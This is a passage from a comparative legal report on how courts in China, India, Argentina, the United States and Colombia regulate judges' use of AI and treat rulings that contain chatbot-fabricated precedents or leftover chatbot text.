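None of the five texts shows what judges do in practice. Chubut's directives were already in force when a judge in the province issued the criminal ruling in the Esquel case with a chatbot's reply still in the text. The directives include court staff's existing use of such tools among their justifications, but give no numbers. Spain's preamble shows that drafting projects exist, but not how often judges accept the drafts.

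The scarcity of rulings like *Evans* is also weak evidence of how often judges use AI, because English judges generally have no duty to mention it. A judge who used Copilot as McNall did could leave out the eight paragraphs about AI that end *Evans*, and the decision would look like any other. Brazil's log could eventually show how many rulings judges wrote with AI, if courts keep it properly and publish the totals. Even a complete log would not show how carefully anyone read the drafts that judges requested.

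## China's rules on consulting AI and explaining departures

In 2022, news reports said that Chinese judges had to consult AI in every case and explain in writing whenever they rejected its advice. Neither Spain nor Brazil requires anything similar of its judges. China's highest court, the Supreme People's Court, has issued two relevant documents, one on searching for similar cases and one on AI, but neither imposes such a duty. Chinese judges do face pressure to agree with software, but it seems to come mostly from how courts monitor them.

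### The 2020 guidance on similar cases

Earlier judgments do not generally bind Chinese courts, so two judges can decide similar disputes differently. On July 27, 2020, the Supreme People's Court issued guiding opinions meant to make judgments more consistent. As Library of Congress' *China* (2020) summarises them, a judge must search for similar cases in four situations:

- Someone has proposed sending the case to a meeting of specialised judges or to the court's adjudication committee.
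- The relevant legal principles are unclear, or courts have not yet settled on one.
- The court's president or a division head orders a search under their supervisory powers.
- "Other relevant circumstances" call for one.

A routine case under settled law therefore needs no search, unless a supervisor wants one. In December 2021 the Supreme People's Court issued further measures clarifying when searches are necessary, according to CMS's *PRC Supreme People's Court Enacts New Document to Unify Standards* (2021).

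The judge handling the case searches for similar cases and is responsible for the accuracy of the search. The judge starts with "guiding cases", which the Supreme People's Court selects for other courts to refer to. Next come that court's other model cases and judgments, then those of the provincial high court, and finally those of the next court up and the judge's own court. The judge can stop at the first level that produces a similar case. A keyword search is enough, so even a compulsory search doesn't require AI.

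The judge must record which platform they searched, how they searched it and how they used the results. The record goes in the case file, either in the trial report or in a separate search report. Trial reports are confidential (*Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search*, from the legal blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, 2020), so the parties and their lawyers cannot check a search recorded there.

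The duty to explain is narrower. If a prosecutor, party or lawyer cites a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court referred to it and why. If they cite any other earlier case, the court can respond in other ways, such as orally at the hearing. Supreme People's Court Monitor predicted that judges would prefer to respond orally, to limit the risk of being held responsible for their decisions. Wang and Sun write in *Commentary on Supreme Court's Guiding Opinions on Similar Cases* that only guiding cases are binding in practice.

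Under the 2020 guidance, when a litigant raises a precedent that officials selected, the judge has to explain in the judgment how the court treated it. The losing side can challenge that explanation on appeal.

### The 2022 press reports

The stronger claim goes back to an article in an engineering journal by Xu Jianfeng, then director of the Supreme People's Court's information centre, and five colleagues. Chen reported on the article for the South China Morning Post in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system* and wrote that AI had a role in every verdict. The technology news site The Decoder, relaying the newspaper's report, wrote that judges must consult an AI system before passing sentence and issue a written statement if they reject its advice.

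The English version of *A New Pattern Framework and Innovative Practices in the Smart Court System-of-Systems* (Xu, Sun and colleagues, 2022) contains no rule requiring judges to consult AI and explain departures from it. It describes software that recommends laws and similar cases, helps to generate legal documents and corrects errors in them. Judges across the country can access these systems from their desks, but that does not oblige them to use any particular tool.

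The article also gives reason to doubt that one machine could be advising every judge. The Supreme People's Court and the local courts must spend their technology budgets separately, so courts at each level mostly build and run their own systems. Xu and colleagues put the number of these systems in the tens of thousands.

Some of the article's figures also changed when they were repeated. Xu and colleagues wrote that the smart courts could cut judges' clerical work by more than 30%, but this became a cut of over a third in judges' average workload. The article's estimate that the public had saved travel worth 200,000 person-years became 1.7 billion working hours, which is equivalent only if a person-year means working about 24 hours a day, all year. Both savings are the court system's own claims, and the second is presumably due more to online filing and hearings than to AI.

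*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) makes a more cautious version of the claim, saying that "in some contexts" judges who disagree with AI rulings must explain themselves in writing. The remark comes in a passage about a system in Hangzhou, and its footnote cites another law-review article rather than a court rule. Some local court may well have such a requirement.

### The December 2022 opinions on AI

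Later in 2022, the Supreme People's Court addressed AI directly in *The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields*. Under Article 5, AI may not decide cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference. All users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time.

The court has kept to this position. Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026) reported that the court's president, Zhang Jun, told the national legislature in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

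| | 2020 guiding opinions | 2022 press reports | December 2022 opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Must the judge consult anything?** | Earlier cases, in four situations | AI, in every case | No, users may decline AI assistance |
| **Must the judge explain a departure?** | In the judgment, if someone has cited a guiding case | In writing, after rejecting the AI's advice | No such duty |
| **How much weight does the result carry?** | Courts should refer to guiding cases unless later law conflicts; other cases are optional | The judge may reject it | Reference only |

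All three accounts leave the final decision to the judge, but they conflict on whether the judge can ignore the software. The December opinions allow this, contradicting the press reports. The opinions could have abolished an earlier rule, but the 2020 guidance never required a search in every case, and the article behind the press reports doesn't state such a rule either. The press reports are therefore wrong about the national rules on this point.

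The December opinions still leave room for pressure on judges. Article 10 directs courts to support software that warns when a decision deviates from the norm, and lists it under court management, next to tools for detecting corruption risks. Article 5 also lets supervisors use AI output as a reference. A judge may turn off an AI research assistant, but the text does not make clear whether the judge can also opt out of a warning system when a supervisor is also a user.

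### How a deviation warning works

The fullest description in English comes from Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*. It concerns Faxin 2.0, a platform that the Supreme People's Court backed and that went live in 2020 inside courts' electronic case-handling systems. The process runs as follows:

1. The software finds similar past cases and shows the judge the usual range of outcomes, such as a band of prison terms.
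2. The judge drafts a judgment.
3. The software compares the draft with its recommendation and issues a warning if they differ materially.
4. The system records the warning under the judge's account, and a court supervisor may then review the case.
5. The system also puts a time and the judge's name on every search, acceptance and override, and sends this data to performance dashboards.

A Chinese study of sentencing, *Research on Artificial Intelligence Assisted Judge Decision-Making*, shows how the comparison in the third step could work. The researchers trained a neural network on 460,486 records from the national judgments website to predict sentences, then devised a coefficient to identify the cases that differed most from the predictions. Misappropriation of funds was among the three offences most prone to outliers. Sentences for it rose with the amount taken and fell if the defendant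 had confessed.

Suppose an accountant takes money from an employer and confesses, and the model predicts two years in prison. The judge drafts a sentence of four years, which sets off a warning. The judge can now shorten the sentence, or keep it and be ready to defend it to a supervisor. (The figures are invented, and Faxin may calculate deviations differently.)

The judge may have a good reason for the four years. Perhaps the accountant emptied a fund for injured workers, and the model has no variable for that. A warning shows only that a sentence is unusual. The researchers had legal experts check whether two of the flags were right, and also found that one variable, whether the defendant had put the money into a business, gave odd results in their analysis.

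None of the five steps requires the judge to write an explanation, so even this system is less strict than the press reported. But it does make a departure visible to people with power over the judge's career.

Ferrari and colleagues attribute the same alerts and time stamps to a newer Faxin model from 2024. However, their footnotes cite a manuscript of an article by Lim and Akdemir, who attribute these features to the 2020 platform. The two papers therefore count as one source, and it is uncertain whether the newer model issues the alerts.

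### Drafting systems in Shenzhen and elsewhere

A deviation warning checks a draft that the judge has written. Several Chinese courts now also have software that writes the draft. A judge who accepts a draft based on the usual precedents will rarely set off a warning.

The best-documented system belongs to the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which built it in 2024 around large language models adapted to law. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) found that judges there regularly make an initial decision, have the model generate reasoning to support it, and then revise that reasoning into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last.

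Judges who keep to that order delegate only the drafting. They still lose the chance to test a ruling by writing out the reasons for it, because a model asked to defend a weak ruling will usually produce something presentable.

According to the official description by the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), the software analyses the facts and key issues of a case, retrieves precedents, generates the reasoning of the judgment and can provide input during the trial. If a judge reads the software's list of key issues before forming an "initial" decision, the software may already have influenced that decision.

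The figures on speed all come from official statements:

- Between July and September, after a June launch, Shenzhen's courts resolved 87,000 civil and commercial cases, an increase of 31%. Each judge in these fields resolved 49 cases a month on average, up from 33 the year before.
- In 2025 each judge in the city handled an average of 744 cases, which was 249 more than in 2024 and 261 above the average for Guangdong province. The court published these numbers in a social media post, which Zheng, in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, reported.

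These gains are large, but they may not all be due to AI. In the first set, output per judge rose by 48.5% and total output by 31%. If both figures use the same baseline, about 12% fewer judges were sharing the work, so some of the gain per judge may reflect staffing. The workload figures are also hard to reconcile. The academy put a Shenzhen judge's average at nearly 600 cases a year, while the court's post implies 495 for 2024. One may count cases assigned and the other cases finished.

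The published totals also measure speed, not accuracy. At 744 cases over roughly 250 working days, a judge handles about three a day, including hearings, and has little time to compare a generated draft with the file. The court says that the system now covers 85 procedures, from filing to document preparation, and that dozens more cities will adopt it.

The Supreme People's Court introduced its Faxin foundation model in November 2024, partly to improve judicial paperwork. The model's database holds 320 million legal documents, judgments and other items, totaling about 3.67 trillion Chinese characters, according to the official announcement that Ferrari and colleagues cite. The database's size is weak evidence of how well the model drafts. The public can also use the model.

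Lower courts have also built systems. In September 2024 a district court in Zhuhai, near Shenzhen, began using a large model that Zheng Xi (2025) describes, in *Technology Companies' Participation in Judicial AI and Its Regulation*, as the first developed and trained by a Chinese court at the lowest level. Hangzhou's Xiao Zhi 3.0, in use since 2019, summarises disputes, evaluates evidence and drafts documents. In one well-publicised case it helped finish a hearing and judgment in under 30 minutes. A study of Shanghai's System 206, a tool for criminal cases, found that officials used it mainly in simple, high-volume cases and that its benefits were uneven.

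Judges may get little preparation for following these rules. The Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, a survey of AI in criminal justice, describes training in the country as neither mandatory nor systematic.

The Shenzhen court has acknowledged the danger of handing over too much to AI. In May 2026, it and three research institutions published the *Guide to the Application of Agent Technology in the Judicial Field*, which covers AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. The first risk it lists is the "hollowing out" of core judicial powers. Liu Zhuang, one of the guide's two drafters, also co-wrote the study of the court's judges, so one of that study's authors has since worked with the court.

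### Whether judges should have to explain departures

A duty to explain departures from an AI recommendation is a serious proposal, even though no national rule requires it. The best evidence for it is that sentences depend partly on which judge imposes them. Wu's *The Boundaries of Sentencing Discretion* (2021) analysed nearly 50,000 Beijing judgments for theft, fraud, robbery, intentional injury and traffic offences. The judge's identity explained 5% to 11% of the variation in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective norm, but a few strayed far from it, some of them for several types of offence.

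Defendants have a fair complaint if their sentences are months longer because of which judge they were assigned. Wu proposes leaving judges near the norm alone and examining the outliers. A duty to explain would require these outliers to record their reasons for an unusual sentence, so others could assess them. Writing the explanation might also reveal that the judge cannot justify the sentence.

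Critics answer that such a duty makes agreement the easier choice. A judge who accepts the recommendation writes nothing extra, while one who departs from it must write an explanation and may attract a supervisor's attention. Chinese courts already evaluate judges on how many cases they close, how often higher courts reverse them and how consistently they follow guidance from above. Lim and Akdemir argue that conformity in these conditions can be a rational career strategy and not just automation bias.

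Fan (2025), in *The Judge under Panoptic Observation*, makes a related argument about monitoring in general. Supervisors used to check a judge's work before and after a case, but digital systems now let them follow every stage. Fan thinks this encourages proper procedure but also a merely formal uniformity. Luo (2026), in *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, thinks the technology strengthens state control, often at the expense of judges' autonomy.

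The norm itself may also be skewed. According to Lim and Akdemir, officials remove anomalies and politically sensitive material from the case databases, so a judge can appear to deviate from a consensus that officials have partly created. Judgments that follow the software then become data for later recommendations. Differences between judges, and Wu's percentages, would shrink over time even if the judges were converging on the wrong sentence. Wang Yijue similarly warns in *On the Substantive Approach to Standardising Sentencing in the Age of AI* (2025) that a precise prediction is not necessarily a just sentence.

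Both sides have a point, but the record would be less useful than it looks, because it would cover only the cases in which the judge disagreed with the AI and therefore probably thought about its advice. Rubber-stamping happens when judges agree with the AI, which they do not have to explain, and a low override rate would not reveal it. To check for it, a court could also ask judges to justify a random sample of the decisions in which they agreed with the AI.

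A contribution to the *Smart Courts, Smart Governance Series*, a collection of academic posts on Chinese courts, recommends that judges form an initial opinion before they consult AI and that the defence get access to the same tools. If judges saved that opinion, a reader could later see whether the software had changed their minds. Access would let the defence, and not only a supervisor, challenge the AI's recommendation. The 2020 guidance similarly lets a party cite a guiding case and get an answer in the judgment.

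A model can draft a justification for an unusual sentence as quickly as for the usual one, so a judge who wants to depart from the usual sentence could have it write the explanation. Departing would then take much less work, but the explanation would no longer be good evidence that the judge had thought about the case.

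## What appeal courts do with decisions that rest on AI text

An appeal court that finds a chatbot's text in a signed ruling has to decide whether the ruling stands. Since late 2025, courts in India, Argentina, the United States and Colombia have given different answers. India's Supreme Court treats any decision that relies on a fabricated precedent as legally void, whatever its merits. The high court of Chubut, in Argentina, requires proof of actual harm before annulling a ruling. The American and Colombian rulings fall between these positions.

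### Four invented precedents in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian rule began with a property dispute in the southern state of Andhra Pradesh. During a lawsuit over an injunction, the trial court appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a site for the court, to record the physical features of the property. The defendants objected to the commissioner's report. On August 19, 2025, the court dismissed their objections, citing four precedents that do not exist. The Supreme Court of India's *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026) lists them (SCC stands for Supreme Court Cases, a series of law reports):

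- *Subramani v. M. Natarajan*, (2013) 14 SCC 95
- *Chidambaram Pillai v. SAL Ramasamy*, (1071) 2 SCC 68
- *Lakshmi Devi v. K. Prabha*, (2006) 5 SCC 551
- *Gajanan v. Ramdas*, (2015) 6 SCC 223

The year 1071 may be a typing slip. The other three citations look entirely normal.

The defendants told the state's High Court that the cases were fake, and the court accepted that AI had generated them. On January 21, 2026, it added a word of caution but decided the dispute on its merits and upheld the order. Under this approach, an order that cites fake precedents can stand if the result is right without them.

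Two Supreme Court justices, P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe, took up the case on February 27. They wrote that how the trial court had reached its decision concerned them, regardless of the merits. They declared that a decision based on fake judgments is misconduct and not a mere error, and they barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report in the meantime.

Sources differ on who supplied the fake cases. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026), a report for the legal news site LiveLaw, says a litigant cited them. The Supreme Court's February order is the better source, and it refers to "the Trial Court deploying" the fake judgments without mentioning any litigant who cited them. The confusion may come from a hearing on May 5, where the justices spoke both of parties who rely on AI material and of research on the judge's side that turns up fake cases. The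 evidence points to the judge, but the order isn't a final finding because the court issued it before the plaintiffs had replied.

### India's "no decision" rule

The same two justices went much further on July 2, 2026, in the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd. & Anr*. Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed another company's loans from the bank. After the borrower defaulted, the bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai to open insolvency proceedings against Essel, and the tribunal did so on August 28, 2024.

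Pooja Ramesh Singh, a suspended director of Essel, appealed. She argued that a corporate reorganisation had moved Essel's liabilities to another company. She also argued that the bank had given up the guarantee, because a renewed loan letter from 2017 did not mention it.

The tribunal had cited six judgments. The Supreme Court looked up each one:

| Citation in the tribunal's decision | What was wrong with it |
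|---|---|
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The citation belongs to a different case, *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Everest Kento Cylinders Ltd. v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | The citation is correct, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *ICICI Bank Ltd. v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate Ltd.*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | The citation does not exist |
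| *V.S. Dempo & Co. Ltd. v. Reliance Communications Ltd.*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | The citation does not exist |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty & Anr.*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | The citation is correct, but the quoted paragraph does not exist |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | The citation does not exist |

Checking the names and numbers against a legal database would have exposed four of the six. *Everest Kento* and *Canara Bank* would have passed that check, and only someone who looked for the quoted paragraphs in the judgments would have noticed the problem.

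The National Company Law Appellate Tribunal did not notice the fakes when it upheld the decision on September 11, 2025. It named all six cases in a one-sentence summary of the lower tribunal's holding, and apparently did not look them up. It answered Singh by relying on clause 8 of the guarantee, which keeps the guarantee in force after a merger, so it did not need to read the precedents. Singh's lawyers seem to have raised the fakes only when the case reached the Supreme Court.

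The appellate tribunal had trusted another tribunal to cite real precedents. The bank stated in an affidavit that that tribunal had found the six judgments through its own research and that the bank's lawyers had not cited them. The Supreme Court's remark that courts and tribunals implicitly trust lawyers to cite real precedents therefore does not explain this case well.

The justices then ruled that a decision that relies on fake or hallucinated precedents is "no decision in the eyes of the law", whether or not the material affected the result. A higher court must set it aside "even if an iota" of such material entered the decision-making. They compared fake precedents to methyl isocyanate, the gas that leaked at Bhopal in 1984, because nobody notices the damage until it is too late. They also said they were determined to adopt AI in courts, with a human involved at every stage.

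The Supreme Court set aside both tribunals' decisions and took no position on who should win. It told the first tribunal to decide the bank's application again, preferably within two weeks, and ordered both sides to keep things as they were until then.

The judgment leaves unclear whether such a ruling ever has legal effect. "No decision" suggests that it never does, so anyone could ignore it, even years later. But the judgment also says that such decisions "are to be set aside", which implies that they have effect until a higher court acts. The difference matters in insolvency, where an outside professional may have spent months acting under the faulty order. The second reading is safer and closer to what the justices did.

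It is also unclear whether the rule covers invented facts. The "iota" passage covers any hallucinated material, but the justices also say their judgment is about fake material presented "as if it were a court precedent". An order that includes an invented witness may therefore fall outside the rule, even though an invented witness can hurt a party more than an invented precedent.

### The leftover chatbot line in Esquel

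On November 17, 2023, someone broke a window of a flat in Esquel, a town in Chubut, and took 2,000 pesos and 400 US dollars. A single judge convicted a man of robbery on June 4, 2025, and sentenced him to two and a half years in prison.

The case depended heavily on footage from nearby security cameras. A police officer who studied it recognised the defendant. A forensic expert found that the man and the car in the footage resembled the defendant and his car. The defence produced witnesses who said he had been working in another town. It also asked the judge to exclude the footage and the expert's report. It complained that it had seen no formal record of how police extracted the footage, and that the date on the expert's report differed from the examination date it had received.

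The judge rejected both objections in section IV of the ruling. The line just above that section read, in Spanish, "Here is point IV re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste".

The defence appealed on other grounds and did not mention the line. The three judges of the local criminal appeals chamber, the Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel, came across it while reading the judge's reasons. On October 15, 2025, in *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025), they unanimously annulled the conviction on their own initiative, though each gave somewhat different reasons.

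Judge Carina Estefanía thought that the judge had probably delegated the decision. She held that the parties and the chamber could not trace his reasoning because he had not disclosed that he used AI or what instruction he had typed. He had also failed to supervise the tool, since he had signed a page that still contained its reply and had named people in section IV whose identities he should have protected. That section ended with a statement that the evidence was valid for the assessment "in the following pages", which suggested to her that he had weighed the evidence before deciding whether he could use it.

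Judge Martín Zacchino was more cautious. Chubut's rules let judges use AI, so he did not think the line alone made the ruling void. Either the lower-court judge had written the section and asked a chatbot to tidy it, or the chatbot had devised the legal answer. The word "re-edited" fits the first explanation, but Zacchino saw no way to tell which was true. The words "without citations" also troubled him, because a reader who can't see the sources can't check whether they are real or relevant.

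Judge Hernán Dal Verme held that reasons of unknown origin are no better than bare assertions. He checked whether the trial judge's spoken verdict could supply the missing reasons, but the trial judge had said only that the two pieces of evidence were valid. He also asked whether the chatbot had information about the defendant's earlier conviction, which could have biased its answer. He did not decide whether the trial judge had delegated the decision.

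The chamber ordered a new trial before a different judge. The prosecution could not show the videos at the new trial, because it had failed to play them at the first. The chamber also sent the file to the province's high court, which supervises judges.

Estefanía conceded that the chamber would never have discovered the AI use without the leftover line. The chamber's approach therefore punishes a judge who forgets to delete a sentence, while a judge who delegated far more to AI but proofread the result would go unpunished.

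### Chubut's high court reverses

The prosecutors appealed, and on March 13, 2026, five high court judges restored the conviction for the time being. Their ruling, the Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut's *Provincia del Chubut c/ Payalef, Raúl Amelio s/ recurso de queja*, reasons as follows:

1. Under the province's code of criminal procedure, a court may annul a decision only if a defect substantially affects a constitutional guarantee or causes a party concrete harm.
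2. An appeal court reviews the reasons that the judge stated. It does not review how the judge arrived at them, because deliberation is secret.
3. Judges need not list the materials they consulted, whether these are books, conversations or software.
4. The province's AI rules bind judges, but breaking them is not a separate ground for annulment.
5. Nobody could reconstruct how the judge had written section IV, but this did not prove that a machine had replaced his judgment or that the defence had suffered harm.

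The second and third steps are strong. A ruling doesn't show how it was written, so a court that annulled every decision of uncertain origin would have to annul nearly all of them. Nobody asks judges which paragraphs their clerks drafted. The high court also feared that judges would be less independent if they had to account for everything they read or rejected.

The high court's conclusion is less convincing. The chamber did not need to examine secret deliberations to find the chatbot's line, because it was in the published text. The line is decent evidence that the judge did not read that page carefully before signing. The high court insists that human control must be "real, critical" and come before the ruling, but it also says that the chamber should have accepted the reasons as the judge's own. In *Cojocaru*, the Canadian Supreme Court also presumed that a judge had decided independently,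 but it let the losing side rebut the presumption. A defendant in Chubut can hardly do so if everything about how the text was produced is secret.

The high court also did not address a possible error in the stated reasons. Section IV refers to the video evidence as "presented and reproduced", but Zacchino pointed out in a footnote that nobody had played it at the trial. The judge may have made that mistake, or the chatbot may have added it. Either way, the high court allows review of this kind of error.

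That error may still matter. The chamber had annulled the conviction without deciding the defence's appeal, so the high court sent the case back for a new panel of the chamber to decide it. The panel can consider only the defence's complaints, but one of them was that the prosecution had never shown the video.

### A new judge for the Mississippi case

On October 22, 2026, the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, vacated the preliminary injunction in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, Judge Wingate's case on the state's diversity law. It told the district's chief judge to assign the case to another judge. It imposed no sanction and, as Robinson notes, did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

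Judge Jerry Smith wrote in his opinion that the proceedings were "a botch job, to say the least". The Fifth Circuit rarely takes a case away from a judge. It has two tests for doing so, and the panel found that the case met both, according to Arrington.

The decision does not clearly show how fabricated text affects an order, because the appeal concerned the August injunction, while the inventions that the opinion lists were in the July 2025 restraining order and, in one case, its corrected version. The majority also found that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedents, which could have been enough to undo an injunction with no invented text. It accused the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", of manipulating the law to serve a policy agenda. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contains the result. The fabrications probably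 mattered most in the decision to reassign the case.

One judge's question at the hearing comes closer to a general rule. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reported that the judge asked whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed Wingate's decision. Chubut's high court also asked about harm, but it lets a ruling stand when what happened is in doubt, while the judge's question implies that doubt should count against the ruling.

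Wingate had defended the errors as clerical and pointed out that neither side had asked him to dissolve or modify the restraining order, according to ABA Journal. That defence would be reasonable for a misspelt name, but it is weaker for invented evidence, and weaker still because the corrected order still contained a fake case.

The outcome hurt the plaintiffs, though they had not written the faulty order. ABC News' *Mississippi DEI ban can go into full effect after Fifth Circuit reversal* (2026) reported that the blocked parts of the law can now take effect. The teachers and students who sued start again before a new judge. They might have lost the injunction anyway because of the legal errors, and they can still ask the full Fifth Circuit to rehear the case.

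The same appeals court had commented on AI in February 2026, in a case with no reported fabrication. A district judge had told the Wall Street Journal about using AI to help with parts of a case on Texas election law. In a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026), the panel said it was uncertain whether that was the case it was reviewing. It repeated Senator Grassley's warning that AI must not replace legal judgment, and added that the public must not get the impression that judges outsource their decisions. Because the judge drew this comment by speaking openly about using AI, other judges may conclude that it is safer to say nothing.

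### False quotations in Sincelejo

Colombia's Constitutional Court decided the Cartagena case, in which a judge had printed ChatGPT's replies. In November 2025 the country's Supreme Court of Justice, which hears ordinary civil and criminal matters, annulled a judgment from Sincelejo in a debt dispute between two women.

The Sincelejo tribunal justified its decision with passages attributed to two Supreme Court rulings, STC13560-2023 and STC4734-2025. Both rulings exist, but neither contains the passages. According to *A Historic Turning Point*, a summary by the Colombian law firm Castillo Grau Abogados, the Supreme Court called this a serious defect of reasoning in STC17832-2025 and said it violated the duty to give truthful and verifiable reasons. The court warned about unverified AI output but did not find that AI had produced the quotations.

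The court did not need to determine where the false quotation came from, because it misleads the parties in the same way whether a chatbot, a tired clerk or a dishonest judge supplied it. Canada's Federal Court took a similar view of the "phantom" quotation in *Horvath*. Under this approach, the losing side does not have to prove what software someone used in chambers.

In STC17832-2025, the Supreme Court also ordered the judiciary's governing council and the national judicial school to circulate the ruling throughout the country, and warned that similar irregularities could lead to more annulments.

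### A draft conviction before closing arguments

The other Colombian case, from Cali, concerned an AI-assisted draft that the judge had not yet issued. A man had been on trial since 2023, accused of sexual offences against a child under 14. Before closing arguments, which were scheduled for 2025, the defence found the draft in the digital case file. It convicted him and sentenced him to 18 years in prison.

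The document was close to a finished, reasoned draft. According to the newspaper El Cronista, it contained transcribed testimony, legal analysis and explicit conclusions about the man's guilt, and it had a signature. The defence asked for the judge's removal, arguing that the judge had prejudged the case. The trial court replied that someone had uploaded the file by mistake and that it was not a final decision.

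The Supreme Court sided with the defence. It held that the document's existence created reasonable doubt about the judge's neutrality, and that a trial loses its purpose if its outcome seems settled before it ends. It moved the case to another judge but kept the earlier stages of the trial valid.

The justices also found passages showing that generative AI had helped structure the analysis of the evidence. They said AI may assist with auxiliary tasks but may not assess evidence in a judge's place or draft decisions that include conclusions about guilt. Spain's rules, by contrast, allow a judge to ask AI for a complete draft and then review it.

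The reason for removing the judge would apply equally to a draft by a human clerk. But a clerk needs days to write a long conviction, so few judges would order one before they had nearly made up their minds. A language model needs only minutes, so a judge who is still undecided could ask for both a conviction and an acquittal and keep an open mind, or ask only for a conviction and find it harder to change course during closing arguments. As far as the newspaper's account shows, the Cali file contained only a conviction.

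In the Cartagena case, the Constitutional Court had to rely largely on the order of the text and the judge's own account to establish that he had decided before consulting ChatGPT. In Cali, the case file proved that a draft existed before the arguments. That is much better evidence of timing, but the defence had it only because of an uploading mistake.

### A right result with one fake citation

An invented case makes the differences between these rulings easier to see. A landlord sues a tenant for six months' rent. The lease is valid, bank records show that the tenant did not pay, and a statute plainly entitles the landlord to the money. The judge decides for the landlord and asks a chatbot to polish the reasons. The chatbot cites one nonexistent precedent alongside the statute, and the judge signs without checking. The tenant discovers the fake precedent and appeals.

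| Ruling applied | What probably happens to the landlord's judgment | Why |
|---|---|---|
| India, *Pooja Ramesh Singh* | A higher court sets it aside | One fake precedent is enough, whatever its effect |
| Chubut's high court | It stands | The statute and bank records support it, so the tenant cannot show harm |
| Fifth Circuit | It stands, perhaps with a rebuke | The appeal court can be confident that the fake case did not sway the judge |
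| Colombia, Sincelejo | It probably stands | The judgment does not rest on the fake case, although the Supreme Court's insistence on authentic sources is strict |
| Colombia, Cali | It stands | Nothing suggests that the judge decided before hearing both sides |

The Fifth Circuit entry is the least certain, because the court's ruling concerned much worse errors and set no rule for a single citation. A Georgia appeals court had vacated the divorce order in *Shahid v. Esaam* over two fake cases, but that order relied on those cases.

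If the statute is ambiguous and the fake precedent settles its meaning in the landlord's favour, the judgment would probably be set aside in all four places. Even in Chubut, an appeal court may examine whether the stated reasons are rational and sufficient, and a reason that depends on an imaginary case is neither. So the choice between nullity and a harm test matters mainly for rulings that were right anyway and for those where nobody can tell whether they were right.

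In a third version, the chatbot chooses the winner and writes accurate reasons with no fake citations, and the judge signs them unread. None of the rulings would help the tenant unless some evidence of the chatbot's role came to light. India's rule would not apply because the precedents are real, and Chubut's high court would find sufficient reasons in the judgment. The Esquel chamber might annul the judgment, but only if the judge had left a chatbot's remark in it.

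### Who pays for a void ruling

A good argument for India's strict rule is that an appeal court upholding a ruling despite a fake precedent has to guess how the judge would have decided without it, and may guess wrong. A fake citation is also a sign that other parts of the draft may have gone unchecked, because a judge who had tried to look up the cited case would have removed it.

The Indian rule also gives losing parties a reason to check citations. A tenant who finds a fake precedent in an otherwise correct judgment gets a new hearing. Under a harm test, the tenant would gain nothing, so fewer losing parties would pay a lawyer to check. Judges who know that the losing side will check every citation have more reason to do it first.

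Rehearing a case, however, mostly hurts the party that originally won. In *Pooja Ramesh Singh*, the bank won in August 2024 but lost that ruling 22 months later over precedents that it says its lawyers never cited. The original ruling may have been right, since clause 8 of the guarantee answered one of Singh's two arguments without any precedent. The tribunal that made the mistake has to hear the application again, but the bank bears the delay and the legal fees.

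Parties could also exploit a rule that voids a ruling over an "iota". A losing party could notice the fake citation early and raise it only if the first appeal fails. It might also benefit from a fake that its own lawyer cited and the judge repeated in passing. An appeal court would presumably refuse to reward that, but the wording of the Indian rule contains no such exception.

Judges who fear annulment could also respond by asking the chatbot to leave out citations. The leftover line in the Esquel ruling suggests the judge there had done this. The resulting text contains no fake precedents, but it is harder for the losing side to check.

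Delay can also be a problem under less strict rules. In Esquel, the defendant was convicted in June 2025. One court annulled the conviction and another restored it. By March 2026, no court had ruled on the defendant's actual complaints, and both the defendant and the people whose flat was burgled were still waiting.

The harm test is cheaper and fairer to winning parties, but its fairness to losing parties depends on who must prove whether the AI text affected the outcome. Only the judge's chambers know whether a chatbot supplied the decisive idea, so requiring the losing party to prove it, as Chubut's high court in effect does, makes the test nearly impossible to meet. A better approach, implied at the Fifth Circuit hearing, is for the appeal court to uphold a ruling that contains fabricated text only if it is confident that the text made no difference. A landlord would then keep a judgment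 supported by a clear statute but lose one that depends on an invented precedent.

Even that test has a drawback, which Zacchino identified in Esquel. Convicted people in Argentina have a right to have a second court review the conviction. If the trial judge's answer on the evidence is worthless and the appeal court supplies its own, the appeal court's answer is the first real one the defendant has received, and he loses the full review he was entitled to. The same problem arises when a court such as the Andhra Pradesh High Court replaces fake reasons with its own. Sending the case back may be the only fair choice for a major issue in a criminal case, but it would be excessive for a minor point in a rent dispute.

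Appeal courts can also limit how much of a case the parties must repeat. The Esquel chamber ordered an entire new trial over a few paragraphs of the written ruling, but in Cali the Supreme Court changed the judge and kept the testimony, including the child's, so it did not automatically have to be taken again. India's two-week target serves the same purpose if the tribunal meets it.

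## Discipline of judges who used AI

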